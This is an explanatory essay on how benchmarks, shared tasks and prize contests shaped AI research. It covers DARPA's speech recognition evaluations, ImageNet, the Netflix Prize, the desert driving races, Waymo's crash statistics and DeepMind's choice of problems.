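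James and Janet Baker had used hidden Markov models for speech in 1974, and John Makhoul of BBN told Koch and Peterson that linguists used to dismiss them as "dumb engineering". Computers had been too slow, and recordings too scarce, to test the method's potential. By the late 1980s, computers were getting faster and recordings more plentiful, and IBM was estimating its own statistical models for dictation from about 250 million words of text. Statistical methods would probably have won eventually without DARPA's contests, but the contests gave skeptics a reason to change their minds sooner, after years of argument had failed to persuade them.

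### Testing every hour

Many people disliked the new system at first. Engineers who agreed with Pierce thought that speech recognition was hopeless and that measuring it would not help. Researchers complained that being told exactly what to do and then tested over and over was "like being in first grade again".

The complaints faded once researchers found they could use the scoring software themselves. Liberman recalls that researchers who had objected to being tested twice a year were soon testing themselves every hour. A team could change its system, run the development data through it and soon see whether the error rate had fallen. If it had, they kept the change and tried another. This is Minsky's hill-climbing, with people making the adjustments.

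Frequent testing can also mislead researchers. If a team tries a hundred changes and keeps the ones that lower the error rate on one set of recordings, some will have helped only by chance and will be useless on new speech. Pallett warned in 1987 that using test material repeatedly to compare methods amounts to training on it. That is why the framework separates development data, which teams can use as often as they like, from test data that the organizers hold back. This doesn't remove the problem entirely, because teams also learn something from each official test. Organizers therefore need a supply of new recordings.

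Most of the gains were small. Liberman writes that an improvement of 1% was a reason to open the champagne, and that error rates generally fell by a fixed percentage each year until they approached a limit set by the task and the quality of the data. Even so, an error rate that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth every year will be about 7% after ten years. A committee watching demonstrations would have struggled to notice a single year's improvement, but the trend was clear on a graph, which program managers could show to whoever was deciding on next year's budget.

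Other groups began taking part without DARPA money. They got free data, a quick way to compare their ideas with everyone else's, and a chance to learn the leading teams' methods.

### Machine learning's "secret sauce"

DARPA went on to apply the format to machine translation, document search, printed text recognition, fingerprint matching and other problems. Later, conferences and companies ran similar contests without DARPA or NIST. Researchers at Bell Labs adapted the MNIST digits from a NIST collection in 1993. By 2015, shared tasks included recognizing people in French television broadcasts and finding a given person or object in episodes of the British soap opera *EastEnders*.

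Liberman compares two conferences to show how much had changed. At a 1983 meeting on applied language processing, none of the 34 presentations used a published dataset or a formal metric. At the main computational linguistics conference in 2010, all 274 used published data and published evaluation methods. These were different kinds of meeting, but the contrast is too large for that to explain. In machine learning, a leading benchmark score later became almost a requirement for publication.

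Donoho calls the common task framework, combined with a focus on prediction, the "secret sauce" of machine learning. He argues that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that have applied the framework systematically, and gives Google Translate and voice recognition on phones as examples of its results.

The history of speech recognition gives this claim some support. The field had a bad reputation and little money, and after it adopted the framework it improved for decades. DARPA chose speech for its military uses, not because it was easy to score. The agency then paid people to record sentences, write transcripts and settle scoring questions such as how many words there are in "Hong Kong". This case therefore doesn't fit the simplest form of the choice effect, in which funders avoid whatever they can't already measure.

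But much else changed over the same period. Interactive AI Magazine's summary of a later history of the field by Liberman and Wayne credits DARPA's quantitative goals and the common task method, along with strong multiyear funding, larger collections of data and faster computers. Liberman thinks the change in research culture probably mattered more than digital data or new machine-learning methods, but he has no comparison that would separate their effects. One of his own examples shows that the common task method was not enough by itself. Error rates on recordings of ordinary telephone conversations were stuck at 20 to 30% around 2000 and later began falling again, though researchers had shared data and a fixed metric the whole time.

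The correlation Donoho saw between the framework and success also has more than one explanation. The framework may have caused the successes, or organizers may have set up shared tasks mostly where data were plentiful, answers were easy to check, and machine learning would have done well anyway. Successes elsewhere may also be harder to notice because there is no score. The full framework was not always necessary, either. Tesauro's backgammon program learned by playing against itself, without a shared dataset or a neutral referee, though the rules of the game provided a crisp metric. Donoho was writing about prediction from data, so backgammon is not a direct counterexample, but it suggests that the score may matter more than the contest built around it.

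### What word error rate leaves out

Word error rate treats every word as equally important. If a captain says, "Do not change course until the tanker has passed," and the machine leaves out "not", the error rate is only one word in nine, or 11%, but the command is reversed. Liberman gives an opposite example. He asked his phone when Hadley Wickham's book *ggplot2* was published, and it wrote "Hadley Wickham zbook". Two of the seven words were wrong, an error rate of 29%, but the search still returned the book's Amazon page first.

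Koch and Peterson write that people knew at the time that the measure was crude, because it did not account for meaning, idioms or a word's role in the sentence. Pallett also asked for the share of sentences with no errors and each system's response time. Speed did not count toward the word score, even though a machine that needs several minutes per sentence is not much use on a ship, however accurate it is.

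Counting wrong words left less to argue about than more ambitious measures did. A metric that gave more weight to important words would be closer to what users want, but someone would have to decide how much worse it is to lose "not" than "the", and the answer depends on what the transcript is for. DARPA's program in the 1970s had aimed at understanding, which is also closer to what users want, and people considered the program a failure even though Harpy met its target.

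Counting wrong words was a crude measure, good enough for the decision DARPA faced in 1988. A system that gets far fewer words wrong than another over hundreds of sentences will almost certainly preserve the meaning more often too. But if the two are only a percentage point apart, the one that scores worse could easily be more useful. The word score therefore became a less reliable guide as the leading systems got closer together, at the same time as teams were celebrating improvements of 1%.

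The contests also left open the questions that many of the losing researchers cared about. The linguists who wrote pronunciation rules wanted to explain how speech works, and a system can transcribe "Columbia" correctly without explaining why people say it in two ways. Liberman points out that a task full of ambiguous evidence is a kind of gambling game, which favors methods that calculate the odds. Statistical systems scored better at transcription, which was all DARPA had asked for.

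Some later tasks had no single correct answer to count errors against. Two people will summarize the same news report differently, and both summaries may be good. Organizers of a shared task on summarization developed a metric called ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a machine's summary has in common with summaries written by people. A program can calculate it almost instantly, and the same texts always get the same score. But a summary can share most of its words with a good one and still get the main fact wrong.

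## How did benchmark scores come to decide what machine-learning research gets done?

DARPA used scores to decide which teams to pay. Later, reviewers at the main machine-learning conferences used scores to decide which papers to publish, although no agency required them to. To justify a new algorithm, researchers largely have to show that it beats the *state of the art*, the best score so far on a recognized benchmark. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this the field's "iron rule", a phrase they borrow from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt.

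Koch and Peterson explain the change by contrasting two ways of judging science. In what they call organic evaluation, three to five reviewers decide whether a journal should publish a paper, and then other scientists gradually decide whether the idea is worth using. They weigh its novelty, cost, reliability and much else, and may take years to find out that an exciting claim was weak. In formal evaluation, somebody sets one standard in advance and everyone learns the result at once. Most sciences reserve formal evaluation for practical questions, such as whether a drug works, but machine learning made it the main way of judging research in general.

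For a while, researchers used other kinds of evaluation alongside benchmark scores. Pat Langley, the first editor of machine learning's first journal, asked for papers that assessed programs on theoretical and psychological grounds as well as by experiment. Papers often included a *learning curve*, which plots a program's accuracy against the number of examples it has learned from. If one program reaches 95% after 50,000 examples and another reaches 93% after 500, the curves would show that the second is better for a doctor studying a rare disease, who has few examples. A results table would list only 95 and 93, with the 95 in bold. Koch and Peterson report that tables have largely replaced the curves.

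Scores suited a fast-growing field because anyone could read them. By contrast, Bernard Koch said in AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022) that for some tasks perhaps only five graduate students could read a paper, go through the code and judge the contribution in detail. With scores, researchers could post results online and build on one another's work without waiting for reviewers or for agreement on theory.

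### ImageNet and the rise of deep learning

In the 1990s and 2000s, several families of methods had similar accuracy but different strengths. People could follow the reasoning of a decision tree, and support vector machines had attractive mathematical guarantees. Neural networks were slow and awkward to train, and by the early 2000s they were out of favor.

ImageNet was a collection of about 1.3 million photographs. Its creators had paid online workers to label the objects in each one. In a yearly contest, programs had to identify these objects precisely enough to tell a Blenheim spaniel from a Welsh springer. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won with an error rate more than ten percentage points below any rival's.

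AlexNet had almost the same design as LeNet, a network from 1989, and differed mainly in size. LeNet had three hidden layers and about 10,000 parameters (the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns), while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million parameters. Its creators could train a network that large because they ran it on graphics chips developed for video games and film effects.

Koch and Peterson searched 90,000 papers, published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading venues, for keywords associated with five approaches to AI. The number of papers on *deep learning*, the use of neural networks with many layers, rose sharply from 2013, right after the contest. Counts for the other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank. Keyword counts can't establish why researchers switched, and the search missed those who kept using older methods in fields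 such as medicine and published elsewhere.

Koch and Peterson attribute part of benchmarks' influence to career incentives. When a contribution's importance depends on beating the best score, improving the leading system is the safest choice. A doctoral student with two years left, for example, will probably gain half a point and have a paper if she adjusts that system. If she tries something new, it may be five points behind after a year, even if it would have been better after ten.

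*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of their study, adds a feedback effect. Large networks scored well but were hard to understand, which made it difficult to judge them on anything except their scores. Scores then became even more important, which favored large networks again. The study calls the result a "monoculture", after the farming practice of growing a single crop, which can be very productive at the expense of variety.

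In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht, accepting an award for a paper they had written ten years earlier, compared deep learning to alchemy because practitioners relied on trial and error and could not explain their results. Yann LeCun, who had designed LeNet, was furious and replied that keeping to methods because you have a theory of them is like looking for lost keys under a street light because the light is better there. Critics of benchmarks could say the same about keeping to problems because you can score them. LeCun's reply is still fair, since a field that insisted on theory would also have neglected promising work.

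### The same few datasets

A score persuades reviewers more if it comes from a dataset they know. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) measured how far this had led researchers to use the same datasets. It used nearly 27,000 papers on 133 tasks, such as face recognition, from Papers With Code, a public catalogue that Facebook's AI researchers ran.

Their measure was the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. If papers on a task use dataset $i$ a total of $x_i$ times, and there are $n$ datasets with an average of $\bar{x}$ uses each, then

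$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_i-x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

Multiplying by $n/(n-1)$ corrects for small samples. The result is 0 if researchers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. Suppose they use one dataset 70 times and three others 10 times each. The differences add up to 360 and the average is 25, so $G$ is 360/800, or 0.45. The correction raises it to 0.60.

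In 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. After adjusting for each task's size and age, the researchers estimated that concentration had risen by 0.113 since 2015. In the example, a rise of that size would raise the most popular dataset from about 62 uses in 100 to 70.

Many of the popular datasets came from other tasks. In half of the tasks, researchers used borrowed datasets at least 57.8% of the time. Only 7.5% of papers on generating images reported tests on data collected for that purpose. Alternatives existed, since most communities had created more datasets than they had borrowed. Koch told AIhub that researchers may know of a more suitable dataset and still need a famous one to give their paper legitimacy. Twelve institutions introduced the datasets that accounted for more than half of all uses, which gives a few universities and companies a lot of influence over what counts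 as progress.

Some concentration on a few datasets is healthy, since a benchmark is useful only if many researchers use it, and good datasets can cost millions of dollars. Koch stressed that the study measured a risk and did not show that progress had been distorted. Researchers in language processing were a partial exception, as they made more of their own datasets and were slower to concentrate on a few.

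### Can a benchmark measure "general" ability?

Borrowed data would matter less if a good score reflected a general ability. One of ImageNet's creators described it as an attempt to "map the entire world of objects". Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no dataset can do this. Their title refers to a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world, opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outside.

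Critics question the *construct validity* of benchmarks such as ImageNet, or whether they measure what people say they measure. ImageNet's creators took their categories from WordNet, a database of English words that linguists had built for other purposes. About 45% of ImageNet's pictures came from the United States and only around 1% each from China and India.

GLUE's creators presented their set of language tests as an evaluation of general language understanding, but they chose the tests without starting from a theory of what understanding a language involves. They informally surveyed colleagues, collected 30 proposals and cut them to eight or nine, mainly for practical reasons such as licensing and whether existing systems still had room to improve.

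A metric can be crisp even when the claim people base on it is vague. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that one of its systems had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to the GLUE benchmark, and called this a milestone toward general AI. SuperGLUE consisted of eight English tasks, such as working out who a pronoun refers to.

Raji and colleagues accept benchmarks for specific practical tasks, which is what DARPA had wanted. For broader abilities, they recommend other methods, such as studying a system's mistakes. They argue convincingly that a high score doesn't prove general ability. But it could still be evidence of something beyond the test, and there are some data on that question.

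### Why did overused tests keep working?

Statisticians warn against reusing a test set, as Pallett did in 1987, and advise researchers to lock it away. Machine-learning researchers instead published their test sets online and constantly checked their systems against them.

Reusing a benchmark can inflate scores through luck alone. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 test images and a system's true accuracy is 90%. Its score will typically be off by about 0.3 percentage points by chance. If researchers try 1,000 equally good versions and luck affects each one separately, the best will score almost a full point above the average. They could publish it as a new record without having improved anything. More than 15,000 papers used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of frogs, trucks and other things, and many of those papers must have involved many trials.

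In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He accepts the standard complaints he lists, including that benchmarks narrow research and favor large companies. But he argues that if AI has really progressed, benchmarks must in some sense have worked, and that someone should find out why.

He argues that benchmarks ranked models reliably even though the scores themselves were unreliable. Models that did better on CIFAR-10 generally did better on ImageNet, and the better ImageNet models did better on many other datasets. As a severe test, researchers built ImageNot, a collection of messy web images that resembled ImageNet only in size, and retrained the main models of the period on it from scratch. The accuracies changed, but the models ranked in the same order.

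This answers some of the criticism, because a lead on ImageNet evidently meant more than skill with ImageNet's own pictures. It gives less support to claims that a system is superhuman. Comparing a model with people depends on its actual score, and the scores did not carry over, even though the rankings of models trained on the same data did.

Hardt thinks the field avoided bad consequences from this "mostly by sheer luck" and that its luck may not last. Language models learn from huge amounts of web text, so one model may beat another because its training data included more material like the test. Giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing can largely correct for that.

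Another difficulty with leaderboards that combine many tests is that adding weak models can change which strong model leads. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by their average position on three tests, and model A leads because it beats model B on two of them. Now add two weak models that come last on those two tests but finish between B and A on the third. A drops to fourth place on the third test, and B takes the overall lead, although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can reorder the top contenders in this way.

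### Data, code and a target

Hardt explains why benchmarks did less harm than expected. David Donoho, the statistician who called the common task framework machine learning's "secret sauce", gives benchmarks much more credit. But in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), he argues that fast progress requires shared data and shared code that anyone can rerun, in addition to a challenge with a fixed metric and a public leaderboard.

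If a field has shared data, shared code and a defined task with a score, a researcher can hear about a result, reproduce it within minutes, change something and post the new score, and others can immediately do the same with the new result. If any of the three is missing, this cycle stalls. The Netflix Prize, a $1 million contest to improve movie recommendations, had data and a score, but teams generally didn't share their code, so others couldn't easily build on it. Medical researchers often can't share their patients' records. Scientists who publish data and code without a defined task have nothing in particular to compete on.

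On this view, a score is valuable because it gives strangers a reason to rerun and improve one another's work. Donoho concedes that the contests DARPA funded in the 1980s were radical in their "narrowness of focus", but he believes AI could not have advanced so far within a decade without this kind of open exchange.

The argument helps explain why machine learning moved faster than other fields that also had powerful computers. But like the "secret sauce" claim, it rests mostly on a comparison of fields that differ in other ways. Donoho also noticed that some large companies were already keeping their methods secret. The strongest systems of 2026 come from such companies, so open sharing may matter less once a single company employs enough researchers to share work internally in the same way.

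### Scores, chips or money?

Benchmark scores alone can't have caused the field to narrow to deep learning, because several families of methods flourished for 25 years after benchmarks began spreading in 1987. Koch and Peterson attribute this variety to slow computers and small datasets, which kept any family from pulling far ahead, and to reviewers who still cared about more than accuracy. Then graphics chips and large datasets arrived, and neural networks could take advantage of them in a way other methods could not.

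Technology companies then funded benchmark-driven research. Google and Facebook had enormous amounts of data and computing power, and products that could use the results. In 2022 the US government spent a little over $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation at least guarantees some improvement, whereas an intellectual breakthrough is unpredictable.

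It is hard to separate the effects of chips, data and the benchmark on the shift to deep learning. ImageNet, for instance, was both the benchmark and the large dataset. The most plausible account is that chips and data made deep learning better, and the ImageNet contest made this obvious to everyone at once, including companies with money to spend. Without a shared score, the shift would probably still have happened, but more slowly and with more argument.

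Donoho gives the 2012 contest a larger role. He thinks other methods would also have improved greatly with the same investment, and points to later work suggesting that a more efficient and explainable design could have matched AlexNet's result. If someone had entered such a design, the billions in investment might have gone to it instead. Koch and Peterson's account of the chips makes this less likely. But if Donoho is right, the direction of a whole field depended on who happened to enter one contest, which is a problem for anyone who defends contests.

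Donoho also describes a field that converged without a leaderboard. Biologists who study gene activity in single cells almost all adopted a software package called Seurat. Within a few meetings, a colleague of his went from asking whether to trust it to saying that nobody would take them seriously without it. Competing packages existed, and Donoho thinks Seurat won largely because it was so easy to use, which suggests that easy sharing can lead researchers to use the same methods even without scores to compare.

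Leaderboards don't have the same influence everywhere, either. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists, mostly students. Those working on language processing felt pressure to compare their results with the state of the art, while those studying privacy, computer systems or how people use computers reported none. Five of the eight had barely heard of language-model leaderboards. The sample is tiny, but the findings fit the idea that the iron rule is a norm of particular research communities rather than an automatic consequence of the technology.

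### Ideas that score badly at first

In *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue that the field's heavy reliance on benchmarks imposes an "exaptation tax" because fewer ideas survive a period of poor scores. In biology, *exaptation* means that a trait which evolved for one function later serves another. For example, bones in the jaws of early mammals' ancestors became part of the middle ear. Ideas can also turn out to be useful in unexpected ways, but only if somebody preserves them in the meantime.

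Researchers tried neural networks for translation as early as 1997, but statistical systems stayed ahead for many years. Anyone with a new approach had to compete with programs that others had spent years tuning. In 2014, "Generative Adversarial Nets" introduced a method in which one network makes images and another tries to spot the fakes. The paper did not claim better results than existing methods. A reviewer doubted that it was strong enough, but the conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

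These examples show that good ideas can score badly at first, but all of them survived, and neural networks made their comeback by winning benchmarks. The paper also traces today's language models to the *attention* mechanism, which lets a network focus on the relevant parts of its input. It credits this mechanism to a separate community of translation researchers, who had been running scored contests for years. Ideas that were abandoned are much harder to find, so nobody knows how much low early scores have held back good ideas.

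The same paper quotes Recht's description of machine learning as a huge genetic algorithm that "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible" and ignores the others. This is the choice effect applied to a whole field. It may well be correct, but the studies of narrowing don't test it. Koch and Peterson counted methods, and Koch and colleagues counted datasets, so a problem that researchers dropped because they couldn't score it would not show up in either count.

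Lotfi and colleagues worry most about research on whether AI systems are safe and share people's values. People have to work out together what counts as safe, as they do with good housing policy, whereas whether an image contains a spaniel doesn't depend on who is grading. If researchers settle on a benchmark too early, they may end that discussion before it has made progress. The paper therefore proposes longer-term funding and protected venues for work that nobody can rank.

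*Position: Benchmarking Is Broken* (2025) takes nearly the opposite position and calls for a single, continually updated testing system with strict quality control, pointing to the care that goes into university entrance exams. Such a system would make scores harder to manipulate, but it would also give whoever sets the tests a great deal of power over what researchers work on, as DARPA had in 1987.

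## What kinds of problem can a prize competition reward?

A prize sponsor with enough money can draw thousands of people to a problem. But entrants spend their own time and money, and nearly all of them will get nothing back. They need to trust that the sponsor will pay and that the winner will deserve it. The sponsor therefore has to write down in advance what counts as winning, in terms that the losers will still accept afterward.

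This excludes many problems. If a foundation offered $1 million for the best memo on affordable housing, entrants would have to guess what the judges think of rent caps, and the losers could reasonably complain that other judges would have chosen them. Some prizes do rely on judgment: juries choose the winners of architecture contests, and Nobel committees reward discoveries that weren't made to meet a published specification. But most Nobel laureates would have done the work anyway. A sponsor who wants strangers to spend years on something they would otherwise ignore needs to make a firmer promise. The Fredkin Prize could promise money for beating the world chess champion because everyone already agreed on what counted as a win.

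### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by mail, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' movie ratings 10% more accurately than its own program, Cinematch. Contestants received more than 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, that 480,000 customers had given to nearly 18,000 movies. They had to predict another 2.8 million ratings that Netflix had withheld.

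The score was the *root-mean-square error*, or RMSE. If $p_i$ is the predicted rating, $r_i$ the actual one and $n$ the number of ratings, then

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-r_i)^2}$$

Suppose a customer gives three movies 5, 3 and 1 stars, and a program predicts 4.5, 3.5 and 2. The errors are half a star, half a star and one star. Their squares are 0.25, 0.25 and 1, which average 0.5, and the square root of that average, the RMSE, is about 0.71. A program that got two movies exactly right and missed the third by two stars would have the same total error but an RMSE of about 1.15, because squaring gives large errors disproportionate weight.

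Cinematch scored 0.9525, so the target was 90% of that, or 0.8572. Guessing each movie's average rating scores about 1.05. Netflix was therefore asking for about as much improvement over Cinematch as Cinematch had made over that method.

Netflix (2006) set rules that left very little to dispute. The company divided the withheld ratings at random into two parts and did not tell contestants which was which. It published scores on one part and used the other to decide the prize, so a team could not win by tuning its entry to the leaderboard. Once a team reached the target accuracy, everyone had 30 days to do better. If two teams tied, the earlier submission ranked first. The judges only had to check that a team's method and code could have produced its predictions, so their opinion of the method did not matter.

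More than 40,000 teams from 186 countries competed for the Netflix Prize, according to Netflix's 2009 award announcement. Toward the end, rivals merged to combine their programs. The winner, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, submitted its entry 24 minutes before the deadline and narrowly beat another merged team. A jury would have struggled to justify giving $1 million to one team and nothing to the other.

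### What Netflix did with the results

Netflix wanted better recommendations but chose rating accuracy as a proxy because it was "easier to evaluate and quantify", according to Amatriain's *Big & Personal*, an account from inside the company. This is a milder effect on the choice of problem than dropping one altogether, since Netflix still pursued better recommendations through a nearby problem that it could score.

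For a while, the substitute worked well. After a year, one team had reduced the error by 8.43% and won an interim prize of $50,000. Its members reported working more than 2,000 hours, and their final entry combined 107 algorithms. Netflix examined the best two. One, matrix factorization, gives each customer and each movie a short list of numbers and predicts a high rating where the two lists match well. The other was a type of neural network. Together they had an error of 0.88, about 7.5% below Cinematch's, so the other 105 algorithms had added only about one percentage point to the improvement. Netflix's engineers adapted the pair to handle more than five billion ratings, and the company was still using them in 2013.

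The system that won the $1 million Netflix Prize blended hundreds of models. Netflix tested some of the system's new methods and decided that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. The company was also moving from DVDs to streaming, which let it see what people watched. It now cared about the order in which it showed titles and about offering enough variety for a household whose members had different tastes.

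Netflix got two good algorithms from the contest, although people sometimes tell the story as if it had paid for something useless. The last part of the improvement was much less valuable to the company than the first. Amatriain notes that inconsistency in customers' ratings also limited accuracy to a level fairly close to the prize target. As with word error rate, the score was a better guide to large differences than to small ones. But Netflix could not have stopped at an 8.43% improvement, because it had promised to pay for 10%.

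### Two races across the desert

Congress had set a goal that a third of the US military's ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015. DARPA found only a few research groups working on driverless vehicles for difficult terrain, and their prototypes were often very slow. It therefore offered $1 million to the fastest vehicle that could drive itself across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in under ten hours. DARPA revised its rules, including the time limit, after hearing from potential entrants, and this consultation probably made the losers more willing to accept the result.

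DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) describes the race held on March 13, 2004. Carnegie Mellon's entry went farthest, but after 7.4 miles it left the road and got stuck on a bank of earth. Three others passed the five-mile mark, and one of them then stopped at a rock the size of a football. The remaining nine got no farther than 1.3 miles, and one of them flipped over at its first right-angle turn. DARPA did not award the prize and announced a second race with a $2 million prize.

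| | March 2004 | October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of course | 142 miles | 132 miles |
| Vehicles that attempted it | 13 | 23 |
| Farthest distance | 7.4 miles | 132 miles |
| Distance of the middle-ranked vehicle | 0.75 miles | 26 miles |
| Finishers | 0 | 5 |
| Finishers within ten hours | 0 | 4 |

Stanford's car, Stanley, won in 6 hours and 53 minutes, about 11 minutes ahead of the next vehicle. The fifth finisher, a heavy truck called TerraMax, had to stop for the night and needed about 13 hours of driving at an average of 10.2 miles per hour. DARPA (2006) reported to Congress that it had kept teams out of the area since July and told them the exact route only two hours before the start, so the desert was in effect a held-out test set.

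Distance and time don't measure everything useful in an entry. The twelfth-placed team, which drove only 26 miles, had built a rotating laser scanner that scanned in all directions, and DARPA singled out the device in its report. Such scanners later became common on driverless cars. DARPA could notice the device because the agency also required technical papers and inspected the vehicles, but it awarded the prize only to the fastest finisher.

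The race also left out much of what makes driving hard. The vehicles followed a prescribed route and did not have to deal with pedestrians or ordinary traffic. DARPA told Congress that safe operation in all environments was still unsolved, and in 2007 it held a third contest, the Urban Challenge.

### How many miles does it take to show that a car is safe?

Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis, began as a Google project under Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's team. By Waymo's published figures, human drivers on comparable city streets are involved in 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or one every 265,000 miles, which is about 2,000 times the length of the 2005 desert course. An average driver would almost certainly complete one drive the length of that course without hurting anyone, and so would a driver ten times as dangerous. Human drivers are involved in a crash with serious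 injuries about once every five million miles.

Waymo therefore needed a lot of driving before it could make a convincing comparison with human drivers. Through June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

Waymo did this analysis itself, although it used public crash reports so that others can repeat the calculation. It raised the human crash rate to allow for an estimated 32% of injury crashes that never reach police records. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%. It also adjusted the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and excluded freeways.

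Some outside support comes from IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a US road-safety institute, which found 68% fewer crashes per mile in four cities, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police. The study covered 50 million driverless miles, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the reduction for injury crashes was 81%, very close to Waymo's figure. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes overall in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but its rate in Austin, where the sample was small, was slightly higher than the human one.

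There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on city streets than human drivers do on average. That average includes drunk and sleepy drivers, so the evidence does not show that the cars are safer than the best human drivers.

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. In another incident, a car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. According to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter), this was the second time that year that safety problems had halted Waymo's freeway service in California.

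Waymo said that the incidents near the construction site involved no collisions or injuries. If so, they would not have worsened its injury-crash rate. But the department worried about what might happen the next time a car drove into a place where people were working. A safety metric could include such incidents, but somebody would have to think of them in advance and decide how many wrong turns into a work zone are as bad as one broken leg. Competent judges could easily disagree about that, whereas nobody had to make a similar judgment to see that Stanley had finished the course.

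### Do prizes bring people to neglected problems?

Organizers can still argue that a clear target attracts people and money that a problem would not otherwise get. The desert races are good evidence for this. Applications rose from 106 for the first race to 195 for the second, 160 of them from new teams. The 43 semifinalist teams included more than 1,000 people, many working in their spare time. DARPA spent about $7.8 million on the 2005 event, plus the prize.

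DARPA had already called the first race a success in 2004, partly because it had led to more than 450 television news segments, but that coverage mainly shows that people found the race entertaining. The improvement over the next 19 months is much better evidence of success. Some of it would have come from giving the same teams more time to fix their vehicles, but it is hard to believe that so many groups would have worked so hard on the same problem without a race.

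Ten years after the first race, an official quoted by DARPA (2014) credited the participants' "fresh thinking". But the prize may have worked as much by redirecting experts as by discovering unknown inventors. Stanford's team, which had not competed in 2004, came largely from an established AI laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's vehicles took second and third place.

Prizes are also a cheap way to buy work. The team that won $50,000 from Netflix spent more than 2,000 hours on the problem, so it earned less than $25 an hour, and almost everyone else earned nothing. The data also attracted researchers. Netflix described its collection of ratings as the largest ever released, and researchers might have worked on it for a much smaller prize, as they did with ImageNet's photographs.

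A more recent contest, the Vesuvius Challenge, helped people begin to read a library of papyrus scrolls that the eruption of Vesuvius turned into charcoal in the year 79. Researchers found the scrolls in the 18th century but could not read them because they fall apart when unrolled. In 2023 the organizers released detailed X-ray scans and offered more than $1 million in prizes. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Common task method*, which recommends such contests to donors, the main rule was to decipher at least 85% of four passages. Three people won by training programs to find the ink, and they recovered more than 2,000 Greek letters, about 5% of one scroll. The next stage offered $200,000 to the first team to read 90% of four scrolls.

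Netflix could compare predictions with ratings it already had, but nobody had a correct transcript of an unread scroll. Experts in ancient Greek handwriting have to look at the images and judge whether the letters are there. A prize can therefore depend on expert judgment, if the experts mostly agree. The recovered text appears to be a philosophical discussion of pleasures such as food and music. Writing rules for a prize for the best interpretation of it would be much harder.

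Renaissance Philanthropy argues that science has too few contests of this kind because a good dataset benefits everyone in a field but often brings little reward to whoever pays for it. It credits the method with the progress at CASP, a contest to predict protein structures. But it quotes an adviser, Mike Frumkin, who thinks the ability to produce new data is more valuable than a fixed dataset, because researchers may not know at first which objective will lead to something useful.

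Prize sponsors learn more about what they want as the work proceeds, but if they change the goal partway through, they break their promise to the teams already competing. In 2009 Netflix planned a second prize with no accuracy target, which would have given $500,000 to the leading team after six months and another $500,000 to the leader after eighteen. Netflix would not have had to guess how much improvement was possible, though it would still have had to choose what to score. DARPA instead ran a series of contests and set a new task for the Urban Challenge once vehicles could cross the desert.

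## Why did DeepMind choose games and then protein folding?

DeepMind, a London AI company, needed problems with scores because it trained its programs to raise them. Demis Hassabis and his co-founders started the company in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence, a system that can do many different tasks at least as well as people. They began with video games, then turned to the board game Go, and later to predicting the shapes of proteins, for which Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Hassabis ran the company until August 2026, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*.

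In Hassabis and Manyika (2026), *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, an interview in *Daedalus*, Hassabis said that DeepMind looks for three things in a problem. The first is a massive combinatorial space, meaning more possible combinations than any computer could try. The second is enough data to learn what that space is like, or a simulator that can generate more. The third is a clear objective to maximize or minimize, such as the score in a game. He also looks for impact, and prefers "root node" problems, whose solution opens up new branches of research.

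A clear objective in this sense is close to a crisp success metric, but it must also be available while the program is learning. A ten-year medical trial can give a clear answer, but too slowly to guide a search through a million drugs. DeepMind's stated policy excludes important problems that have no such objective, at least with today's techniques, so the choice effect there is deliberate.

Hassabis gave the same three tests in his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), but by then the work on games and proteins was already famous, and people often remember their successes as more planned than they were. Statements he and his colleagues made when they chose each problem are better evidence of their reasons.

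### Learning from the score in Atari games

In August 2010 Hassabis was talking mainly about neuroscience. He said in The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* that it would be "crazy to ignore the brain" as a guide to building general intelligence, and that he was interested in the brain's algorithms.

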